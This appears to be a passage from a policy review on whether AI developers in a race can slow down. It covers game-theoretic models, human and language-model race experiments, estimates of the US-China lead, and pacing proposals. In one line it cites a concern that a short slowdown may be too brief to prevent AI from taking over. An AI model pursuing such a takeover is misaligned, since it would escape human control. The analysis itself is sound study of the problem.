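Each team in the original model makes a single choice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe instead let two states decide when to deploy a technology that becomes safer as they learn more about it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. But if the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to gain an advantage, and the danger falls if it draws level. If the same holds in larger groups, the number of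 developers alone doesn't determine the danger, because a newcomer's effect depends on how far behind and how hostile it is.

Repeated dealings also give developers a way to punish each other, which is the best theoretical reason to expect small groups to hold back more easily. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary intermediary that arranges for AI labs to share computing power and data. Because such deals speed up development, the intermediary charges a fee equal to the expected harm (a Pigouvian tax) and spends it on safety research. Two labs matched this way could avoid the fee by making their next deal directly, but the intermediary would shut them out of later deals if it noticed.

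A lab complies if those later deals are worth more than the fee it would save. If evading the fee saves 1 and access to the intermediary is worth 0.5 a year, the lab complies as long as it values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's. Kapelko argues that having few labs helps because they are almost certain to deal with each other again, so they have more to lose from exclusion, and because everyone in a small group can see who broke the rules. Merchants in close-knit trades such as diamond dealing have long enforced agreements this way.

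The argument is plausible, but Kapelko states the link between small numbers and compliance without deriving it from the model. The violation Kapelko considers is also only evading a fee. A deal between two labs leaves traces at both, while a lab that secretly trains a model faster than it promised needs no partner. Having few developers gives an inspector fewer places to look, but it doesn't make any one of them easier to inspect.

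### Who enters the race

All these models fix the number of teams in advance. In an all-pay contest, where every team pays for its research whether or not it wins, how many teams enter depends on what they expect to gain. Suppose that two teams each want the best chance of winning they can get without expecting to lose money, and that each dollar buys less of a chance as total spending rises. If the stronger team breaks even when total spending reaches $10 billion and the weaker one at $8 billion, the stronger team spends $10 billion. The weaker team stays out because it would lose money on every dollar it spent.

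Only the strongest team enters such a race, or several if they are exactly equal. If the stronger team instead wants the highest profit, it stops spending earlier, which may leave room for a weaker rival. AI does not fit the strict version of this contest, because dozens of companies were still building competitive models at the end of 2026. Some presumably earn enough without coming first, and others may overestimate their chances. The contest still shows why the number of developers is hard to treat as a cause on its own, since a larger prize or cheaper research can attract more teams and also make each less careful.

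### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested the effect of group size by having language models play a race game they adapted from an experiment with human pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance 1 step, or develop unsafely, advance 1.5 steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything. A winner that had played unsafely in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this, depending on the version of the game, and one that had done so less often had a proportionally lower chance.

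Seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played in pairs. Over the first five rounds, their average rate of unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans. Only two small OpenAI models played in larger groups, each against copies of itself.

| Players | Unsafe play, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe play, GPT-5.4-nano |
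|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size for either model. This is only weak evidence against the theoretical models, because Pham and colleagues ran just ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and had no two-player races that matched the larger ones. Adding players also changed the payoffs. The players split a fixed income each round, but playing safely still took 1 point from each of them. If all of them played safely, each gained 0.33 points a round in a group of three, broke even in a group of four and lost 0.2 points in a group of five.

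It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a comprehension test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Unsafe play also rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when Pham and colleagues told models to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one. Group size never changed either model's rate of unsafe play by more than 11 points, while the two models differed by at least 60 points at every size.

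## Why would a developer that is behind hold back?

A laggard, a developer clearly behind the leader, can easily see joint restraint as a plan to keep it in second place. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If both developers halve their speed, the laggard needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present position, and the leader will have moved on by then. If only the leader halves its speed, the laggard catches up in a year. A laggard that wants to win would therefore like the leader to slow down, but has little reason to slow down itself.

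### Gambling and giving up

A laggard may also have less to lose from taking risks. In a contest that only the top score wins, a laggard certain to score 8 will lose to a leader certain to score 10. A gamble that scores 11 one time in five and 0 otherwise averages only 2.2, but it gives the laggard a 20 percent chance of winning. In an AI race, the gamble might be to skip safety tests, and everyone else would share the damage if it failed.

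Earlier experiments with contests support this reasoning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarizes their findings: people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect varies with the contest's rules and with how a person did in previous rounds.

Economists who study patent races have found that falling behind can make a competitor give up. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a firm even slightly behind may drop out at once if it has no way to leap ahead, because it would pay for research and still lose. Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar results in 1985. In 1987 they added luck to their model of the race and found that the leader tries harder than the laggard, and that both try hardest when the race is close.

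Suppose the prize for finishing first is worth 10, research costs 1 a month, the leader needs six months to finish, and the laggard needs eight. The laggard would spend 8 and win nothing, so it stops. But if it could save three months by skipping safety tests, it would finish in five and beat a leader that kept testing. Being behind therefore deters a developer only if it has no such shortcut, and AI developers can skip safety tests.

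A developer discouraged by being behind slows down without any agreement, which makes the race safer while the leader stays well ahead. If the leader pauses, the developer behind has a chance again and a reason to speed up. Developers that are behind are also less discouraged when second place is profitable, as it seems to be for the many AI companies that sell cheaper models than the leaders do.

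### An experiment on falling behind

In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The game that language models played in *Humans Are More Diverse* comes from this experiment. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played one race against another, both acting as companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round both chose safe or unsafe development, knowing each other's earlier choices and position. The table shows how many points a player earned in a round.

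| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The steps, the 100-point prize (worth £2) and the winner's risk of losing everything worked as they did for the language models. The risk was highest for someone who always played unsafely, at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Races lasted nine rounds on average. Players who tied got 50 points each and faced the same risk as a winner, while losers faced none.

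From the second round on, participants played unsafely 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher risk. They had also expected that a person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play, but the data did not support this either.

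The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Unsafe play was more common in this version, at 64 percent. But 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version, and the difference in unsafe play was not significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

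The findings on falling behind come from exploratory analyses run after the planned tests had found nothing. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafely after their rival had just done so. The researchers estimated that a player who played unsafely half the time after a safe move by the rival would do so about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. Players who began the race with an unsafe move were also more likely to play unsafely later, but this link was no longer clearly significant once the analysis included the rival's last move and the players' positions.

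Being behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one of the two full regressions (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.11). When a player's own last move had been unsafe, the same estimates suggest that players who were behind were slightly less likely to play unsafely again. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance to test appetite for risk, the effects of position and of the rival's last move both fell just short of significance.

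The design may also hide a tendency for players who are behind to gamble. Both players started level, so a player could fall behind only by playing safely more often than the rival, and those who fell behind therefore tended to be more cautious people. An AI developer is more likely to be behind because it started later or has fewer chips than because it was more cautious.

### When safe play can last

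Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated when mutual safety is an equilibrium. Two players who always play safely can expect 59 points each over nine rounds, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. If one of them always played unsafely instead, it could expect 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. That is less than 59 when the maximum risk is above 51.5 percent, so neither gains by switching. Mutual unsafe play is also an equilibrium up to a maximum risk of 92.1 percent, so between these two levels the race is a stag hunt.

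This calculation assumes that players choose once and never change. A player who makes a single unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who always plays safely wins by half a step, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. When the researchers allowed strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safely was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safely and then copy the rival, so both players played safely throughout. At 10 and 60 percent, both players ended up playing unsafely in every round.

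When the risk of a setback is 90 percent, someone facing an unsafe rival is better off staying half a step behind, because only the winner bears that risk. But an AI developer that is behind would also suffer if the leader lost control of its AI, which gives it a reason to want the whole race stopped.

### What a laggard gains from a pause

A developer that is behind and expects to lose gives up little by ending the race, and it avoids the danger of whatever the leader would have built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice for two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause.

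A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. Losing control of the AI costs both states *C*. This happens with a probability of 15 percent if the winner raced, and never if the winner paused. The leader's chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on the uncertainty about the technology, σ. When both states make the same choice, it is

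1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With σ at 0.1, this gives the leader a 50 percent chance when the gap is 0, 73 percent when it is 0.1 and 88 percent when it is 0.2. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. The table uses the model's formulas, with the same σ and *W* at 1, to show how high *C* must be before each state prefers to pause.

| Capability gap | Leader, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if leader pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader races |
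|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At a gap of 0.2, racing while the rival pauses raises the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 97 percent and the laggard's from 12 to 38 percent. If *C* is 3, a mutual pause is an equilibrium when the states are level or 0.1 apart, but at a gap of 0.2 the leader pauses and the laggard races.

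A wide capability gap can also favor restraint. If *C* is 5, two equally capable states may still race because neither trusts the other to pause. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

A laggard is much more willing to pause when losing the race would hurt it less. At a gap of 0.2, halving the winner's advantage lowers the value of *C* at which the laggard joins a pause from 3.6 to 1.3. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore persuade a laggard to pause even if it doesn't think the danger alone justifies doing so.

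These results seem to contradict the idea that a laggard gains most from an agreement, but a pause in this model does not stop the race. Both states continue at maximum safety, and the leader still wins 88 percent of the time at a gap of 0.2.

A laggard can have the most to gain from an agreement to end the race and still need inspectors to make it comply. Suppose *C* is 2, the gap is 0.2 and a world without superintelligence is worth 0.3 to each state. If both race, the laggard can expect −0.2 and the leader 0.45. Ending the race would therefore make the laggard 0.5 better off and the leader 0.15 worse off. But the laggard would still be tempted to cheat, because if it secretly carried on alone and was sure to win, it could expect 0.55 instead of 0.3.

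The model has only two countries, which choose once and agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to achieve, but they did not test this.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The American case against slowing down assumes that China would take advantage. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In June he had said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, as Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026) reported. The two remarks are compatible, since a government can want talks without wanting to pause, but the June remark fits the view that whoever is behind can gain from an agreement.

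Chinese officials have criticized the American proposals without saying what China would do if both countries slowed down. Amodei's September essay called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI development, but also for continued limits on selling it advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

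Much of the Chinese criticism is about China being locked into second place. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while using restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like under such restrictions. If a joint slowdown left the restrictions in place, China would have to give up speed while the United States kept its main means of staying ahead.

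Some of China's advisers have rejected a slowdown more plainly. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, Gao Wen, a member of the country's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He argued that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology. That position rules out a deliberate slowdown but could allow costly safety standards. Gao advises the government and does not speak for it.

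Chinese companies have said more about their ambitions than about slowing down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention this plan as an example that opponents of a moratorium use. Zhipu put artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) ahead of quick profits despite a market slump, according to Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that "restraint is a strategy". But Liu (2026), in *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋*, connects his restraint with a preference for original research over popular consumer products, not with safety.

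These companies also compete with one another. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A Chinese company that slowed down alone could lose customers and investors to Chinese rivals even if every American developer slowed down too. A pause in China would need either a government order or an agreement among several trailing companies, though Bessent treats China as a single player.

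China may not be trying to win the race that Bessent describes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. In that case, American claims that China will never pause could be partly self-fulfilling. Their argument is more convincing about the Chinese government's public conduct than about companies such as Alibaba, whose stated goal is superintelligence.

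Developers of open-weight models have another reason to refuse. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) describes Amodei's plan as requiring tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. These rules would delay an American company that keeps its models on its own servers, but Alibaba, whose open-weight Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, would have to stop distributing them as downloads.

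However, a leader's pause may help some laggards less than it appears. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training new models on their outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. A developer that relies on distillation can use a pause to catch up, but will find it harder to overtake the leader because the leader has released nothing newer to copy.

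The United States and China have so far agreed only on measures that don't slow either of them down. In September Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow down. The side that is behind can easily accept such terms, because they don't reduce its chance of catching up and it may learn from the other side's testing methods.

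## Can a developer that is ahead afford to slow down?

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be first, so it can use its lead to work on safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this idea in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. He argued that when developers publish their methods, rivals stay close together, and the leader has less time to stop and add safeguards.

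*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries in September 2026. Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, those projects could overtake them, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

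A developer with a six-month lead can delay its own work by up to six months before it loses that lead to a laggard that keeps working at the leader's old speed. The laggard catches up after six months if the leader stops, or after twelve if the leader halves its speed. In both cases, the leader is then six months behind where it would have been at full speed.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to learn how to make AI systems behave as intended. He also thinks the timing of a slowdown matters, and that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers now.

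### How large the leads are

Estimates of the American lead over China are mostly shorter than a year. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* put it at several months or more, and argued that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could extend it to 12 to 24 months. Raschka's estimate of 93 days and Barry's of six to seven months concern open-weight models from any country. Only the longer lead that Anthropic hopes for would be long enough for Amodei's extra year or two.

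The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese counterparts. Wang's estimate covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If each is at least six months ahead of its Chinese counterparts and none is more than nine months ahead, they are at most three months apart. One company could then delay alone for no more than three months before an American rival passed it, while all three could delay together for at least six months before a Chinese company caught up. The second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, would let them use this longer lead.

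A leader can delay longer and still stay ahead if the laggard works more slowly. A laggard working at half the leader's old speed would need a year to match what the leader did in six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would itself slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and weaker models and algorithms to steal. If so, the usual estimates of the lead understate how long the United States could wait.

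When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Suppose two developers each gain one unit of capability a month, and the leader is six units ahead when its AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of its research. The laggard needs another six months to reach that point, and the leader gains 18 units in that time. The laggard's research then speeds up too, so the lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has tripled. The leader can still pause for six months before the laggard catches up, but a thief who copied its latest model would gain three times as much as before. If the laggard's research had sped up at the same time as the leader's, the gap would have stayed at six units, which the laggard could close in two months if the leader paused.

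Bauschard objects that "lead in AI" is too vague to settle how far a country can safely slow down. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. He argues that a gap matters for security when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance by letting it launch cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from. A leader six months ahead on general tests could therefore be level, or behind, in the ability its government cares about most.

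### Why a leader might let its rival catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. There is also a safety threshold for capability, which rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

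A laggard can therefore race without adding to the danger until it draws level. The leader can avoid the risk by slowing to the speed of the threshold, but this lets the laggard catch up and take some of its profits. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader accepts this because the laggard will also slow down once the two are level, and both can then stay at the threshold permanently. If the leader starts somewhat above the threshold, it stops completely and waits. The risk continues during the wait because its existing systems are still too capable for current safety measures.

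In the other main equilibrium, both firms always race. If the leader slows down, it gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead, because the laggard continues at full speed after catching up.

Which of these equilibria exist depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the extra profit from racing. A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, the same progress by its rival lowers them at a smaller rate *β*, and the threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full speed. In the simplest version, the risk is the same at any height above the threshold.

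If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the rate of disaster is below this figure, both firms prefer racing together to keeping to the threshold together, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps them there permanently. If a firm keeps to the threshold while its rival always races, its growth is lower by (1 − *g*)*α*. When the rate of disaster is above this second figure, slowing down is worthwhile even against such a rival, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the rate is between the two figures, keeping to the threshold and always racing are both equilibria.

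For example, if *α* is 60 percent a year, *β* is 40 percent a year and *g* is one half, the two cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent a year, or about a 10 percent and a 26 percent chance of disaster within a year. The last column of the table shows the largest lead, in months of full-speed progress, that a leader at the threshold would give up to reach joint pacing. It also assumes that the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year.

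| Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Equilibria | Largest lead the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Only racing | None |
| 11% | Racing and pacing | 3 months |
| 14% | Racing and pacing | 8 months |
| 18% | Racing and pacing | 16 months |
| 30% | Only pacing | Any |

A larger lead allows a longer delay, but it can also make the leader less willing to slow down because it has more to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at a risk of 11 percent, a leader six months ahead keeps racing even if it is certain that the laggard would stop once it caught up, because the leader would lose too much profit while waiting. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause because it would probably still win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's leader has to give up its whole lead.

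Faster safety progress favors pacing. If the threshold rises at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the two cutoffs fall to about 5 and 14 percent. Racing becomes less dangerous because safety measures keep up better, but it also adds less to profits, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is stronger. Patience also favors pacing when risk grows with distance above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

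The model has only two firms, and its main result depends on that. The leader lets the laggard catch up because doing so ends the race. With a third firm behind them, the first two could slow down together and the third could later pass them. To slow down, the leader would have to expect every firm behind it to stop in turn, and all of them would be taking its customers in the meantime. A third firm far enough behind might not matter for years, but several companies are close together at the frontier.

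The model also leaves out the usual reason for using up a lead, which is to do more safety research. Its threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a pause gives safety researchers more time but not more staff or computing power. The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which real developers do not. A leader that thinks it is still below the threshold has no reason to slow down.

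### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing is harder when firms can hide what they have built. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the firm deploys it, so during the delay a firm can secretly race while its rival keeps to the threshold. If the delay is six months and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the cheat gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

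An agreement can survive a longer delay when the risk is higher. With the table's numbers, joint pacing survives a delay of up to about six months at a yearly risk of 11 percent and nearly three years at 18 percent. Below 10 percent it fails even with almost no delay, and above 26 percent it survives any delay, because a firm then prefers to keep to the threshold whatever its rival does.

Firms can therefore make pacing easier by revealing their internal progress. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among customers, safety and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures. An auditor who sees a sudden shift towards capabilities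 research could warn rivals well before a new model appears. With many developers, the one that reveals the least would determine how long cheating could go unnoticed.

### Computing power as a lead

A country that is only a few months ahead in research may be much further ahead in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack has in mind measures such as capping the computing power that companies use for research while letting them continue to deploy AI.

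A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, so it can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Extra experiments bring diminishing returns, because some can begin only when others have finished. Parrack therefore estimates that this advantage makes research about 1.9 times faster when both labs have equally capable AI, which is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87).

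By this estimate, an American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29 percent of its computing power. If it used 57 percent for research, twice as much computing power as its rival used, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers. A leader with such an edge could slow down for as long as it liked, whereas one with only a six-month lead could slow down only until its rival caught up.

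Parrack also thinks that slowing down may set the United States back less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and steadier work might avoid such setbacks. American companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. Without better security, China could close much of the gap overnight by copying a model, so the United States could lose much of its lead even if it didn't slow down.

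Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China. This assumes that the United States matches China's research computing only once. If three American labs each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 15.

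Other estimates of the overall gap are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributed 77 percent of the computing power it counted to the United States and 12 percent to China, a ratio of about six to one. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made an earlier version of the argument, starting from a ratio of ten to one and estimating that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost perhaps 1 to 2 percent. Those demands were far milder than the slowdown that companies discussed in 2026.

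The step from computing power to research speed is the weakest part of the argument. If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast, Chinese labs would fall almost six months further behind every year, yet after several years of chip controls most estimates of the gap are still under a year. Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and loopholes in the controls. If, as Parrack thinks, computing power matters more as AI does more of the research, that could also explain why the gap has not widened so far. But if copying keeps Chinese labs close, extra computing power will not give American labs a lasting lead until they can prevent the copying.

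RAND also points out that companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models, so a shortage limits China's deployment of AI more than the quality of its best model. This is stronger support for Parrack's claim about how many AI systems each country can run than for the claim about research speed.

Parrack raises three objections to the argument. One is that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If the leading Chinese lab has a third of China's total, for example, pooling would triple the computing power it can use and cut an American lab's advantage from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.2. Under the square-root rule, the American lab would then work only 8 percent faster. The number of American developers matters because a country with nine times the computing power can be barely ahead if it divides that power among rivals who do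 not cooperate.

A second objection is that export controls might fail. The American advantage depends heavily on limits on chip sales to China. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between enforcing those limits strictly and bargaining over them with China, and predicted a policy somewhere in between. A slowdown that would leave the US ahead with a nine-to-one advantage may not do so with a three-to-one advantage, and developers cannot recover the lost time if the policy changes during the slowdown.

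The United States might also lose its lead by accident. A government that believed its companies were nine months ahead could plan a six-month delay, then find that they had been only three months ahead. The ability to run more copies, which Parrack points to, offers some protection if the two countries end up level, but less if China reaches a dangerous ability first.

A strict cap on capabilities research could erase a leading developer's advantage in computing power. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over. Under this cap, an American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese lab's computing power would have only about four-fifths as much for research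 as the Chinese lab if the Chinese lab kept using 64 percent. Parrack's argument therefore applies better to a moderate slowdown than to one strict enough to cause a year's delay.

China's reaction could also change the calculation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that because China objects to being locked into second place, the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that Beijing might then act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. A leader may be able to slow down without losing its lead, but if that lead keeps growing, the laggard may still have no reason to join.

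### What leaders do with a lead

Companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Having more developers raises the chance that at least one will release such a system and give OpenAI this option.

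In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company used them. It said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It committed instead to delaying development when it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to Bostrom's idea, but if several companies are nearly level and none thinks it is clearly ahead, such a rule would not require any of them to wait.

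Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term. But he agrees with Amodei that the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

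Critics suspect that a leader's call for everyone to slow down serves its own interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, according to Stan. A common slowdown does tend to keep the leader in front, while a leader that slows down alone gives up its position. What a company gives up before others agree is therefore better evidence of its intentions than what it proposes for everyone. Anthropic's early commitment to embedded evaluators is some evidence of this kind, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

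A developer must also gain a lead before it can use that lead to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that is behind can still set an example, though with less influence. Mowshowitz doubts the strategy of seeking a lead because a company that races for first place encourages others to race too. If the race for the lead brings dangerous systems forward by a year, a six-month delay at the end does not make up for it.

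A leader could limit its losses by pausing on a trial basis. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if others do not follow. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples suggests that a leader can lose little from such a trial. In the example, a leader with a small lead slows to the speed of the threshold, lets its rival draw level, and then resumes racing because the rival never slowed down. It ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had also slowed down, the leader would have been about 7 percent better off, so a 17 percent chance of that would have justified the attempt.

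A company would lose more from a trial pause if it had a larger lead, or if several rivals all had to follow. It would also need to be able to tell whether they were following. Irving warns that a promise to pause only if others do would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they rarely do. A company that had paused first would face much the same difficulty in deciding when to resume.

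## What happens when developers judge or tolerate risk differently?

Two developers with equal leads and the same rivals can still make opposite choices about a dangerous step, such as letting a new model design its successor. The one that goes ahead may think the danger is smaller, accept more risk for the same reward, or value the reward more. Outsiders see the same decision in each case, but what would change the developer's mind depends on its reason for going ahead.

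A simple rule keeps these reasons apart. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that the step ends in disaster, *W* its gain from success and *L* its loss from disaster. On average it gains (1 − *p*)*W* − *pL*, so it presses on if

*p* < *W*/(*W* + *L*).

When *W* is 1, the cut-off is 10 percent if *L* is 9 and 20 percent if *L* is 4. A low *L* can mean that a developer minds a disaster less or that it is more willing to take risks. The table compares a cautious developer with three others that press on.

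| Developer | Estimated chance of disaster | *W* | *L* | Cut-off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15% | 1 | 9 | 10% | Holds back |
| Less worried | 5% | 1 | 9 | 10% | Presses on |
| More tolerant of risk | 15% | 1 | 4 | 20% | Presses on |
| Keener to win | 15% | 2 | 9 | 18% | Presses on |

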